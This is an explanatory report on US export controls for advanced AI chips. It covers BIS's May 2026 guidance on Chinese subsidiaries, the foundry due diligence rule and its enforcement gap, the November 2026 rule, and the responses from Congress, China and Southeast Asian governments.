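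For data centers, BIS recommended a written statement that the site can run the servers, backed by a visit or an independent auditor. It said sites that can run at least 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips "merit additional scrutiny", because they could give Chinese companies enough computing power to train AI models for military or intelligence use. At about 130 kilowatts per rack, 10 megawatts would power about 77 racks, or about 5,500 Blackwell chips. The threshold doesn't trigger a license requirement, and many ordinary commercial data centers exceed it. The server maker's order for 50 racks would need about 6.5 megawatts, but it might still need the extra checks because BIS looks at what the whole site can run.

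Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that in recent enforcement cases, a customer's signed certification did not protect a seller who had other evidence that it was probably false. BIS also forbids sellers to "self-blind", which means avoiding information that would show they need a license.

The document also bears on whether sellers had fair notice during the disputed year. BIS told them to check for a Chinese ultimate parent on the same day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which supports its claim that the headquarters test had stayed in effect. But it also told sellers to warn customers about license requirements, and the warning it suggested covered only shipments to or within particular countries. Sellers also had another reason to check for a Chinese parent, because BIS had just warned about training AI models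 for Chinese companies. A seller could have followed the whole document and still concluded that selling to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary called for caution but not a license.

### What chance does a license have?

BIS is unlikely to grant a license for a Chinese subsidiary outside China. It applies a presumption of denial to every ".a" data-center chip, including those it is willing to license for China itself.

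The more favorable policy, which took effect on January 15, 2026, lets BIS decide case by case on chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, observe that the policy seems tailored to Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as examples. The makers' figures support this, since the MI325X's TPP is less than 1% below the limit.

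| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for a buyer in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The ceiling depends on performance, so some of Nvidia's smaller Blackwell graphics chips may fall below it. The Blackwell chips that companies buy to train large AI models exceed both limits.

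Only exports from the United States qualify. A seller that shipped H200s directly from Taiwan to Shanghai would face a presumption of denial, so the chips must enter the United States first. There, an American laboratory with no ties to the seller or the buyer tests a sample from the shipment to confirm the chips' performance. The importer also pays a 25% tariff that President Trump announced the day before the policy took effect. Morgan Lewis notes that Trump linked the tariff to an earlier plan to allow H200 sales to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

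The seller must also certify that the chip model was already on sale in the United States and that exporting it will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The condition about American orders could have blocked every sale. Senator Warren argued in January that BIS would approve no H200 licenses if it applied the rule in good faith, because American demand "far outstrips supply". Mortlock and colleagues expected BIS to approve at least some applications. BIS did, and by July Kessler was telling Congress that few chips had shipped compared with the number of licenses. BIS had expected the policy to bring in only about 100 more applications a year.

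None of this helps a subsidiary outside China, and BIS gave no reason in the rule for treating subsidiaries worse than buyers in China. An applicant can try to overcome a presumption of denial, but BIS doesn't seem to have published how often anyone has succeeded.

Any server makers that had been selling to Chinese subsidiaries should therefore have lost business because of the guidance. No server maker or distributor seems to have said publicly since June 2026 that it canceled orders or lost customers for this reason. That fits Nvidia's claim that its partners had been following the rule all along, but a company that had been breaking it would also have good reason to keep quiet.

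### Sales made during the year of doubt

After the guidance appeared, the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggested that companies review recent transactions, distributor relationships and how they take on new customers, and consider voluntary self-disclosure if they found a problem. The sales most at risk were ".a" servers shipped between May 13, 2025 and May 31, 2026 to countries outside the original 45.

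Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is $300,000 (raised to $374,474 by 2025 through inflation adjustments) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For AI servers, twice the transaction value is almost always higher. A single Blackwell rack at $3.2 million could bring a penalty of $6.4 million, and the order for 50 racks could bring $320 million. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which could be worse than a fine for a server maker that depends on American chips. For willful violations, a court can impose a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation and send individuals to prison for up to 20 years.

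BIS rarely starts from the maximum penalty. Under the guidelines it revised in September 2024, the starting penalty depends on whether the company reported itself and whether BIS considers the case "egregious", for instance because managers knew they were breaking the rules. For a $10 million sale, the upper limits of the starting penalty are as follows.

| | Company reported itself | Company did not |
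|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | $5 million | $10 million |
| Egregious case | $10 million | $20 million |

Self-disclosure halves the penalty limit in both rows, and BIS can reduce the penalty further for cooperation or a good compliance program. A company can send a short first notice and take up to 180 days to complete its account. But it gets the credit only if the notice arrives before the government has learned of the violation from another source and begun an investigation. Hawkins's report in June that officials were looking into such sales gave sellers a reason to decide quickly whether to disclose.

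Sellers also have good reasons not to report. A seller that relied on the May 2025 announcement has a serious fair-notice defense, and disclosing the sale would give BIS the facts of a case it might otherwise have missed or lost. A report to BIS also doesn't bind the Justice Department, which has its own disclosure policy for companies that may have committed crimes. But BIS treats deliberately hiding a significant violation as a reason for a higher penalty, and it has five years to bring a case.

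The choice probably depends most on what the seller knew. A company that got a written opinion from its lawyers in 2025 that the sale was legal, and shipped openly to a named Chinese subsidiary, has a decent defense and needs the discount less. A company whose staff removed the parent's name from the paperwork has a much weaker defense, and its conduct looks more like the willful conduct prosecutors pursue.

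### Data centers that already have the chips

The guidance left data centers in a better position than sellers. Without it, data centers would have had a serious problem with General Prohibition Ten, which bans dealing with items known to have been supplied illegally and covers even people who had no part in the export. BIS had read the prohibition broadly in May 2025, when it warned companies worldwide that merely using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate it, because Huawei had probably developed or produced them in breach of US controls (Wiley Rein, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance*, 2025).

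The prohibition covers sixteen activities, including buying, selling, financing, lending, transporting, using and servicing. BIS's allowance for "bona fide operators" of data centers covers only use, storage, disposal and servicing. An operator can therefore keep its servers running and replace a broken fan. It is less clear whether the operator can move the racks to another building, or whether a bank can refinance a loan secured on them, if the operator or bank knows the original sale lacked a required license.

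Many buyers rely on the server maker for repairs and software updates, but the manufacturer is not obviously an "operator" of the data center. If it concludes that it sold the racks illegally, it may be barred from honoring its own warranty. Under the EAR, a company that tells BIS about a violation can also ask for permission to keep dealing with the items. A replacement Blackwell chip would need its own license in any case.

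BIS did not define "bona fide operator", and Baker McKenzie thinks the term could cover several kinds of companies. One company may own the building, another the servers, and a third the cloud service that runs on them, and all three could reasonably claim to operate the data center.

The Chinese subsidiary that bought the servers might be able to claim the allowance too. BIS did not exclude Chinese-owned operators, which are the most likely to have received chips in breach of the headquarters test. The allowance covers operators "otherwise" acting consistently with the EAR, which suggests that the missing license alone would not disqualify them. A subsidiary that told the seller who owned it has a reasonable argument that it is bona fide, but one that hid its parent would struggle to make that case. This reading is inferred from two or three words, so an operator with a few hundred million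 dollars of servers would want firmer assurance before relying on it.

The allowance lasts only "until further notice", so BIS could end it with another notice on its website. BIS has not promised a wind-down period or said whether operators would have to switch off the servers, return them or apply for licenses to keep them if the allowance ended. Companies normally expect to use AI servers for several years, so operators have to plan and borrow without knowing whether they can use the servers for that long.

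The allowance also doesn't cover growth. Baker McKenzie advises operators to recheck their obligations whenever they take on new clients, add capacity or change what they offer. For data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, the November 2026 rule is in effect the further notice, since it gave them 90 days to get a license if they want to continue.

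## Why did senators say that chip foundries were still a gap?

In October 2024, TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found that TSMC had made a key component of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors. TSMC was not supposed to make anything for Huawei, which had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, had ordered the component and presented it as its own product.

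The main figures come from an August 2026 letter to Kessler by Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China (House Select Committee on China, 2026). TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, for Sophgo, a figure Moolenaar took from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Huawei obtained millions of dies, the unpackaged chips cut from those wafers, in 2023 and 2024. TSMC faces a possible penalty of $1 billion, twice the value of the wafers, and has stopped working with other customers over similar concerns. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

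If Huawei got at least two million dies for $500 million, each one cost $250 or less. At the prices in Megaspeed's records, the same money would buy about 11,000 finished Blackwell chips. This comparison makes the dies look like a better deal than they are, since each still needs packaging and expensive memory, and an Ascend processor is much weaker than a Blackwell. But a Chinese company with a decent chip design of its own can clearly get far more silicon for its money from a foundry than from a server maker.

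The headquarters test alone could not have prevented this. Sophgo was a Chinese company, so TSMC already needed a license to send it restricted AI chips. But TSMC relied on its customer to say how powerful the finished chip would be and who would use it, and Moolenaar writes that Chinese companies and their fronts "could simply lie" about both.

### How the Foundry Due Diligence Rule works

BIS published the Foundry Due Diligence Rule on January 16, 2025, a day after the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule requires a foundry to treat an advanced chip as restricted until someone BIS trusts shows otherwise.

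The rule applies to logic chips (chips that process data, as opposed to memory) made with "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced manufacturing technology, including many chips unrelated to AI, such as phone processors. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export one, BIS presumes that it is a ".a" chip and that its designer made or marketed it for data centers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that without the presumption about data centers, a designer could avoid the ".a" class by calling the product a gaming chip, as long as its TPP was low enough.

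The foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The designer vouches for the chip's performance. BIS must have approved the designer individually, or the designer must have a temporary status called "authorized".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other restricted places, and confirms that it has too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved does the packaging and confirms the transistor count.

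The limit is 30 billion transistors, rising in later years to as many as 40 billion for chips without high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. A transistor count is a cruder measure than TPP, but the foundry can estimate it without relying on the customer. It multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors that the foundry's process fits into each square millimeter. TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits roughly 90 million, so a die about 18 millimeters on each side has 30 billion transistors.

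Authorized status is for designers that are in Taiwan or a close US ally and have no Chinese headquarters, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, whose lead author is a former TSMC lawyer. The foundry must fill in a vetting form for each authorized designer and report to BIS every quarter. Chinese designers can't become approved or authorized, so CSIS advised them to use an approved packaging company outside China.

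BIS meant authorized status to be a stopgap. Designers originally had until April 13, 2026 to apply for full approval, and would then keep the status for only 180 days from the date they applied. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to December 31, 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process applications.

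If nobody overcomes the presumption, the chip is classified as a ".a" chip, but that classification doesn't by itself require anyone to get a license. The license requirement was in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), the paragraph in which the AI Diffusion Rule had required licenses for ".a" chips worldwide.

### How non-enforcement weakened the rule

Suppose a design company in Singapore, with no visible Chinese owner, orders a 7-nanometer chip from a foundry in Taiwan and says the chip is for video processing. Under the January 2025 rules, the foundry would have to verify the chip in one of the three ways or apply for a license. If BIS does not enforce the worldwide requirement, the foundry must still presume that the chip is restricted, but it can ship restricted chips to Singapore without a license, so it loses nothing by skipping the checks.

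Khan had made this argument when he said that BIS had arguably nullified the foundry rule. In May 2026 BIS kept the license requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, which in principle covers chips they order from a foundry as well as servers they buy. But according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the non-enforcement policy still applied to "destination-based controls for transactions that do not involve" such companies, and a front company is set up to make its orders look like those transactions.

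BIS also could not easily defend the foundry rule by pointing out that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, as it had done for the headquarters test. Before January 2025, a foundry did not need a license to ship a ".a" chip to a Singaporean designer with no known Chinese owner, so the requirement was new for such a company.

The better argument for BIS is that the Foundry Due Diligence Rule is a separate regulation, which the May 2025 announcement did not mention. The law firm Miller & Chevalier wrote in mid-2026 that, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, it "remains in effect". BIS also treated the rule as in effect. When it extended the deadline in April 2026, it predicted that the change would produce 20 more approved designers and 75 more requests for advisory opinions, which would be odd if it had abandoned the rule. Yet in the same document BIS pointed readers to § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)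 for the license requirement, without saying whether it was enforcing that requirement for foundries. So the rule could be in effect without BIS enforcing the license requirement when the designer is in Singapore.

### From the Sunday notice to the August letters

Members of both parties accepted that Chinese subsidiaries should need a license. Moolenaar thanked Kessler for the guidance and called it "a critical step". On June 1, the day after BIS issued the guidance, Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim criticized the administration for possibly letting the chips go to Chinese companies' overseas units and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, Alper reports.

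The senators' statement was mainly about the past year's sales. McGuire had already raised the foundry question on social media. According to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole*, he argued that Chinese subsidiaries could use the same gap to order advanced chips from TSMC, and that BIS had not made clear whether it was enforcing the extra checks.

On June 8, Kim and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Kessler asking him to directly address orders for custom chips from Chinese companies' subsidiaries. They wrote that the gap would "substantially undermine every other restriction" on China's access to computing power, according to Reuters' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). They added that controls "offer no meaningful protection to American national security" if a company can avoid them by ordering from the world's most advanced foundry. Neither BIS nor TSMC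 immediately responded, according to the Miami Herald's copy of the story.

The senators described the problem slightly differently from McGuire, who by then was talking about front companies. The difference matters because the guidance arguably already covered subsidiaries that were open about their Chinese parent, but it did much less about companies that hid a Chinese parent.

BIS seems to have considered addressing foundries in the follow-up it posted on June 17, but the published version doesn't mention them. Warren later pointed out that BIS first uploaded the file under a name beginning "fdd-faqs" and then renamed it "May-31-FAQ" without explanation. FDD is the industry's abbreviation for the foundry due diligence rule. On June 23, Politico ran a story by Ari Hawkins headlined "Commerce nixed tighter China guidance for chipmakers". The headline and the filename suggest that BIS drafted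 answers about foundries and then dropped them, though an employee could also have misnamed the file.

Kessler came closest to a public answer on July 14, at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on BIS's budget. According to Warren, he testified that a chipmaker supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls, but did not confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide license requirement. His testimony is consistent with an unnamed BIS official's statement to Bloomberg in June that there had never been a loophole for Chinese firms.

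Kessler was probably right about the law. If the Singaporean designer secretly has a parent in Shenzhen, the headquarters test applies, and the foundry may be liable even if it was deceived. But this doesn't answer the objection, because foundries can't reliably tell which customers are fronts. That is why the foundry rule makes them check the chip or get BIS's permission before they ship. A later penalty can't recover a few million dies that have already shipped. The threat of one might still make foundries careful, especially if it were $1 billion, but TechInsights found TSMC's work in the Ascend processors only after Huawei had them.

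Warren used a legal power to demand records from Commerce. The Export Control Reform Act requires Commerce to give "any information obtained at any time" under the export regulations to the chair or the senior minority member of the responsible committee. As the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, Warren could make the demand without Republican support. Her letter, as published by the committee, is dated July 17, but the committee's press release *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) gives the sending date as July 23.

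Her argument was that the foundry rule "works only if the underlying license requirements are actively enforced". She gave BIS until August 7 to hand over six sets of records. Besides its written advice on sales to Chinese-headquartered buyers, she asked for:

- anything BIS had written to foundries or packaging companies about whether they needed a license for chips under the foundry rule
- all license applications for those chips since May 13, 2025, and what BIS decided
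- anything BIS had told any company about whether the rule's license requirements were still in effect
- the foundries' quarterly reports and their vetting forms on authorized designers
- every draft of the June 17 document, and any internal assessment of what the non-enforcement policy did to the foundry rule

The quarterly reports would probably be the most useful. If foundries had stopped filing them after May 2025, or had started listing fewer customers, that would suggest they no longer thought the rule had any force. The license applications would show whether foundries still asked permission to ship chips they could not verify.

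Warren overstated one point when she wrote that BIS's actions had brought back "the very circumstances" in which Huawei got its chips. An exact repeat of the Sophgo case would have been harder in July 2026. Sophgo is Chinese, so a foundry would have had to presume that its advanced chip was restricted, and BIS had just said that it enforced the license requirement for Chinese companies. Moolenaar also blurs the distinction between Chinese designers and others when he gives Sophgo as an example of shipments to designers outside China. The route remained open to a similar company that hid its ties to China better.

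On July 27, Warren sent another, broader letter, this time to both Lutnick and Kessler (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She cited reports that BIS had stopped issuing licenses on time, failed to meaningfully update the Entity List, and left important rules unenforced.

Moolenaar's letter of August 6 was friendlier, but he agreed that the non-enforcement policy had created "ambiguity" about whether foundries such as TSMC could skip the checks. He called the foundry rule "indispensable" to keeping the American lead over China, and suggested two ways BIS could remove the ambiguity. It could issue another short guidance document, like the one from May 31, confirming that the worldwide license requirement still applied to exports from foundries. Or it could formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and, in the same regulation, add a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging companies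 to § 744.23.

Guidance would have been quicker than a new regulation, but it would have had the same weakness as the May document, because BIS would again have been enforcing one use of a paragraph and ignoring the others. A regulation would have given the foundry rule its own license requirement.

Moolenaar also asked for a staff briefing by August 31 on BIS's plans and on whether it had found any chips that Chinese companies obtained because a foundry ignored the rule. Four days after he wrote, his committee, the House Select Committee on China, issued a press release, *Moolenaar* (2026), that got the history slightly wrong. It said the Biden administration had included the headquarters test and the foundry checks in the AI Diffusion Rule in 2024. The foundry checks were not part of that rule. If they had been, the May 2025 announcement would have suspended them outright.

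BIS does not appear to have published a reply to any of these letters, and neither Warren nor Moolenaar seems to have released records or an account of a briefing. BIS may have answered privately.

### Did any foundry use the gap?

There is no public evidence that a foundry used this gap. Moolenaar wrote that "to our knowledge" TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect, and that many companies already seemed to think the license requirement still applied. He had no obvious reason to defend the foundries, since he was asking BIS to tighten the rules on them, but he did not say how his committee knew. Warren quoted a Politico report, which said only that the gap "may be allowing an unknown number of high-end semiconductors to reach Beijing".

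TSMC also had its own reasons to be careful. It already faced a large penalty over Sophgo, and CSIS cites reports that foundries like TSMC had stopped shipping orders for packaging at Chinese plants, even when BIS had approved the packaging company. The rule didn't require them to go that far. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, also told reporters in early June 2026 that demand had exceeded what the company could supply. An unknown designer would have struggled to get a large order on the newest production lines, though perhaps less so on the older 7-nanometer process, which was good enough for Huawei's Ascend.

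Samsung and a few other foundries can also make these chips, and one short of customers might take more risks than TSMC. But a foundry that ignored the rule would have been risking a great deal on an unconfirmed reading of a press release, when the regulator was already pursuing TSMC, the market leader. Most likely, the foundries kept checking, and few or none of them used the legal gap, but it was still worth closing. Moolenaar worried partly that a company that got caught could use the ambiguity "as cover".

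### What BIS changed for foundries in November

BIS dealt with foundries in the rule it published on November 19, 2026. It adopted half of Moolenaar's proposal for a new regulation by formally rescinding the worldwide license requirement, but it did not list a separate worldwide requirement for foundries among the changes. The presumption now depends on narrower license requirements that BIS clearly intends to enforce. They cover the countries that needed licenses before 2025, the five that BIS added in November (Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil) and Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere.

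BIS also made the presumption harder to overcome. It says this reduces the "number of pathways" for designers in places where AI chips need a license, and that the government will gain oversight of companies from certain countries that use chip factories elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster, the change depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, and affects only designers that are neither approved nor authorized.

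According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean trade newspaper Electronic Times, a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packaging company no longer helps a designer overcome the presumption if the designer has a location or parent in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five added countries. Only approved or authorized designers can still overcome it. Authorized status is for designers in Taiwan and close allies, so a Singaporean company will generally need BIS to approve it individually.

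According to the article, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in Southeast Asia that divide an AI chip into pieces, each below the transistor limit, and have Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them. Counting the transistors on each chip is a poor defense against that. Examining the designer may work better, if BIS has enough staff to do it and can detect deceptive paperwork.

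The burden falls partly on companies that have done nothing wrong. Small designers without approved status had been the main users of the packaging routes, one article reports, and 24 packaging companies worldwide had BIS's approval to vouch for chips. Six are Korean, including Samsung, and the article describes fears that Korean foundries and packagers will suffer. A start-up in Malaysia designing a camera chip may now have to wait for a decision from BIS, even if its chip has a tenth of the number of transistors that would make it suspicious.

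The table shows where this leaves a foundry that can't overcome the presumption, assuming it delivers the chips in the designer's own country.

| Designer | License required in the January 2025 text? | Was BIS clearly enforcing that after May 31, 2026? | License required since November 19, 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company in China | Yes | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| Openly Chinese-owned company in Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes |
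| Company in Singapore with no visible Chinese owner | Yes | No | Yes, unless its parent is American |
| Company in Mexico with no visible Chinese owner | Yes | No | Apparently not |

Banks and Kim got most of what they asked for. BIS has now dealt directly with Chinese subsidiaries that order custom chips, wherever they are, and with front companies in the countries where it thinks diversion is most likely. Warren wanted BIS to confirm that it was enforcing the worldwide requirement, but BIS abolished that requirement.

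If the company in Mexico secretly has a Chinese parent, the headquarters test still makes the sale illegal without a license, but the foundry again has to discover the parent itself. BIS tells foreign foundries to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership, although it presents this as part of complying with the new limits on renting out computing power. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the list of five after consulting other officials. BIS could therefore extend the license requirement to Mexico if front companies began to appear there, but a foundry might already have shipped the first orders by then.

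## How did China's government and companies respond?

China's Commerce Ministry criticized the May 2026 guidance four days after BIS issued it but announced no countermeasure. In November the ministry threatened to retaliate against BIS's broader rule, but it did not appear to have done so by early December. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance seem to have said little in public. They had other ways to get computing power, although Beijing itself limits how many Nvidia chips they can bring into mainland China.

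### A mild answer in June

Spokesperson He Yongqian answered a question about the guidance at the ministry's June 4 briefing. According to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), she said the United States had repeatedly abused export controls "under the pretext of national security", harming the legitimate rights of Chinese companies and disrupting international trade and the global chip supply chain. She urged Washington to correct its practices and stop discriminating against China.

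The charge of discrimination has some merit. The headquarters test singles out companies by nationality, regardless of how a subsidiary behaves, and it applies American law to sales between two foreign companies. BIS responds that the parent company can use the servers from China. In the reported remarks, the spokesperson didn't address that argument except by calling national security a pretext.

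Her point about supply chains is harder to connect to the guidance, which disrupted no legal trade if BIS is right that the license requirement never lapsed. If Chinese subsidiaries had been buying servers without licenses, the guidance cut off that supply, but she did not say they had.

She threatened no retaliation, and China does not appear to have retaliated over the guidance afterwards.

Two days after the briefing, Liu reported in the South China Morning Post that trade lawyers and industry insiders expected much less fallout than the "geopolitical fireworks" suggested. They reasoned that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries were already barred from freely buying the chips. That argument holds only if sellers had been obeying the restriction. One industry source claimed that subsidiaries had bought hundreds of thousands of chips during the disputed year. If so, losing that supply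 would have hurt them badly, regardless of what the law had been.

### A threat in November

On November 16, BIS announced its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, which also required licenses for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day in much stronger terms. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) quotes the reply at length.

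| | June 4 | November 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | China has "consistently opposed this" | China is "strongly dissatisfied" and "firmly opposes" it |
| Agreement between the two presidents | Not mentioned | The US measures depart from it |
| What China asked for | An end to the "erroneous practices" | A return to consultation |
| If the US carries on | No threat | Countermeasures |

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun also criticized the rule the same day. He called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised "necessary steps" to protect China's interests, according to *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (蔺, 2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for US laws applied to conduct abroad.

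The Commerce Ministry did not say which understanding between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump it had in mind. The two had met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the results as new bodies for trade and investment, a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs, better communication about AI risks, and an extension of the trade truce to January 10, 2027. None of these is a promise to leave chip controls unchanged. But the truce had involved export controls before, when BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule in 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. Beijing could reasonably argue that a major new control went against the spirit of the arrangement.

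China had threatened to act if the United States persisted, and the rule took effect on November 19, the day Xi hosted Trump in Shenzhen. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls and quotes analysts who thought Beijing was in no hurry. On December 1, the Commerce Ministry complained about export controls again, this time while objecting to a US advisory on the risks of doing business in China. It announced no countermeasure over chips in the remarks reported in Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026).

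China may still act. The truce runs out in January, and data centers have until about mid-February to get licenses for large-scale rentals to Chinese companies. Beijing could wait to see how BIS handles the license applications before deciding whether to respond.

### Why was the second answer harsher?

Neither ministry has explained the difference, but the most convincing inference is that the November rule took away much more. The guidance restated a restriction that BIS, most law firms and at least some sellers thought was already in force, while renting chips had been legal until November. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that a Chinese company could pay by the hour to use top Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Thailand. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese companies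 dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented computing power.

A stronger protest in June would also have been awkward. If the ministry had claimed that the guidance placed a new restriction on Chinese companies, it would have implied that they had been buying chips without licenses, while US officials were looking for such sales.

The state of trade talks is a weaker explanation for the difference between Beijing's responses in June and November. In June, three weeks after the first summit, Beijing had good reason to keep the dispute small. It had at least as much reason in November, with the truce close to expiring and Trump about to visit, yet it made the threat anyway. The timing may even have encouraged the threat, because Washington announced the rule three days before Trump was due to arrive and a mild reply could have looked weak. The threat was conditional and came with a request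 for talks, so it also gave Beijing something to bargain with, with little downside.

AsiaOne reports that the Trump administration began closing loopholes in the chip rules. Beijing may have expected further controls and wanted to discourage them.

### What could Chinese companies do instead?

A company that could no longer count on buying Blackwell servers for a Malaysian subsidiary had three main legal alternatives in June. It could rent chips from a data center with an acceptable owner, use Chinese chips, or apply for Nvidia models that the US government would license for China.

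Renting chips was the closest substitute for buying them, because the company got the same chips in the same region. Liu says Chinese technology companies turned to data centers in Southeast Asia to train their next models. This option had started to narrow before the November rule. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China. That condition excluded providers built around a single Chinese customer, though large providers with a mix of customers could meet it.

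Chinese chips are a better substitute for US chips in China than abroad. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that they had taken over much of the Chinese market by August. But BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend processors anywhere could violate US rules. If a subsidiary filled its Malaysian data center with them, Malaysian landlords, banks and customers might not want to take that risk.

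The third option was Nvidia's H200, which BIS has licensed for China case by case since January 2026. It is an older chip with less than half the computing power of a B200, but companies can use it with the Nvidia software they already have. Beijing limited access to the H200 more tightly than the US did.

### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia chips

In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), relaying a report by the technology publication The Information, adds that each company had to state how many chips it wanted and why. The combined total might be under 200,000. Officials wanted to meet demand for AI without undercutting Chinese chipmakers, and were also concerned about cybersecurity. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?*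 (2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept working toward self-sufficiency.

The first deliveries were small. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, and a few other companies expected similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Ten thousand H200s have about 22% of the computing power of the 249 Blackwell racks that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded ordering in July 2025.

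US licenses allowed for many more, up to 100,000 chips per company according to James. Beijing required each company to keep most of those chips outside the mainland, but BIS's easier terms for H200s apply only to users in China and Macau. Hong Kong is the only large place that meets both conditions, because the EAR treat it as part of China while Beijing treats it as outside the mainland.

Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, and that the city can't power them. A server with eight H200s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so keeping 90,000 of the chips there would take about 115 megawatts before cooling, more than the 96 megawatts Megaspeed reserved in Malaysia.

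| H200s | Number | Compared with China's legal AI computing power at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by mid-August 2026 | About 20,000 | About 1.6% |
| Possible limit for all companies | Under 200,000 | Under 16% |

The percentages are based on Epoch AI's figures for the chips China had legally imported or made. They treat an H200 as equal to an H100 in raw computing power. No later change to Beijing's limits seems to be public, so these August reports are the best available guide to its policy in late 2026.

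Beijing's limits on H200 imports make the American rules hurt Chinese companies more. A company that can't buy Blackwell servers in Malaysia might otherwise make up part of the loss by importing H200s to the mainland, but Beijing allows this only on a small scale. The limits also weaken the Commerce Ministry's complaint that Washington is harming Chinese companies, because part of the shortage is Beijing's choice. Beijing would argue that American controls have made it unsafe to depend on Nvidia, and that Chinese chipmakers need customers to improve.

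Beijing's limits may also help explain its anger in November. The limits pushed Chinese companies to look for computing power outside the mainland. The headquarters test already blocked them from buying the best chips there, so renting mattered more.

### What the companies have said

None of the three large Chinese internet companies seems to have said publicly how the May guidance affected it. ByteDance is private and doesn't publish regular financial results. Alibaba defended its Singapore subsidiary, Apex, after the US government blacklisted it in November, but that dispute was about smuggling.

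Alibaba reacted very differently to the original controls. On November 16, 2023, the day before the headquarters test took effect, it dropped a plan to spin off its cloud business, saying the expanded US chip restrictions had made the unit's prospects uncertain. Tencent told investors in November 2025, midway through the disputed year, that it would spend less on equipment than planned because AI chips were in short supply. This is weak evidence that Tencent did not think its foreign subsidiaries could buy as many Blackwell servers as they liked. But the company may have wanted the chips in China, or its lawyers may have advised against relying on BIS's press release.

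### Malaysia and Singapore

The guidance left Malaysian and Singaporean companies free to buy chips without a license, so their governments had little reason to object. The November rule did affect those companies, and both governments responded within two days.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data center operators should comply with the US rules. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. Johari also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once it officially received the requirements, according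 to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

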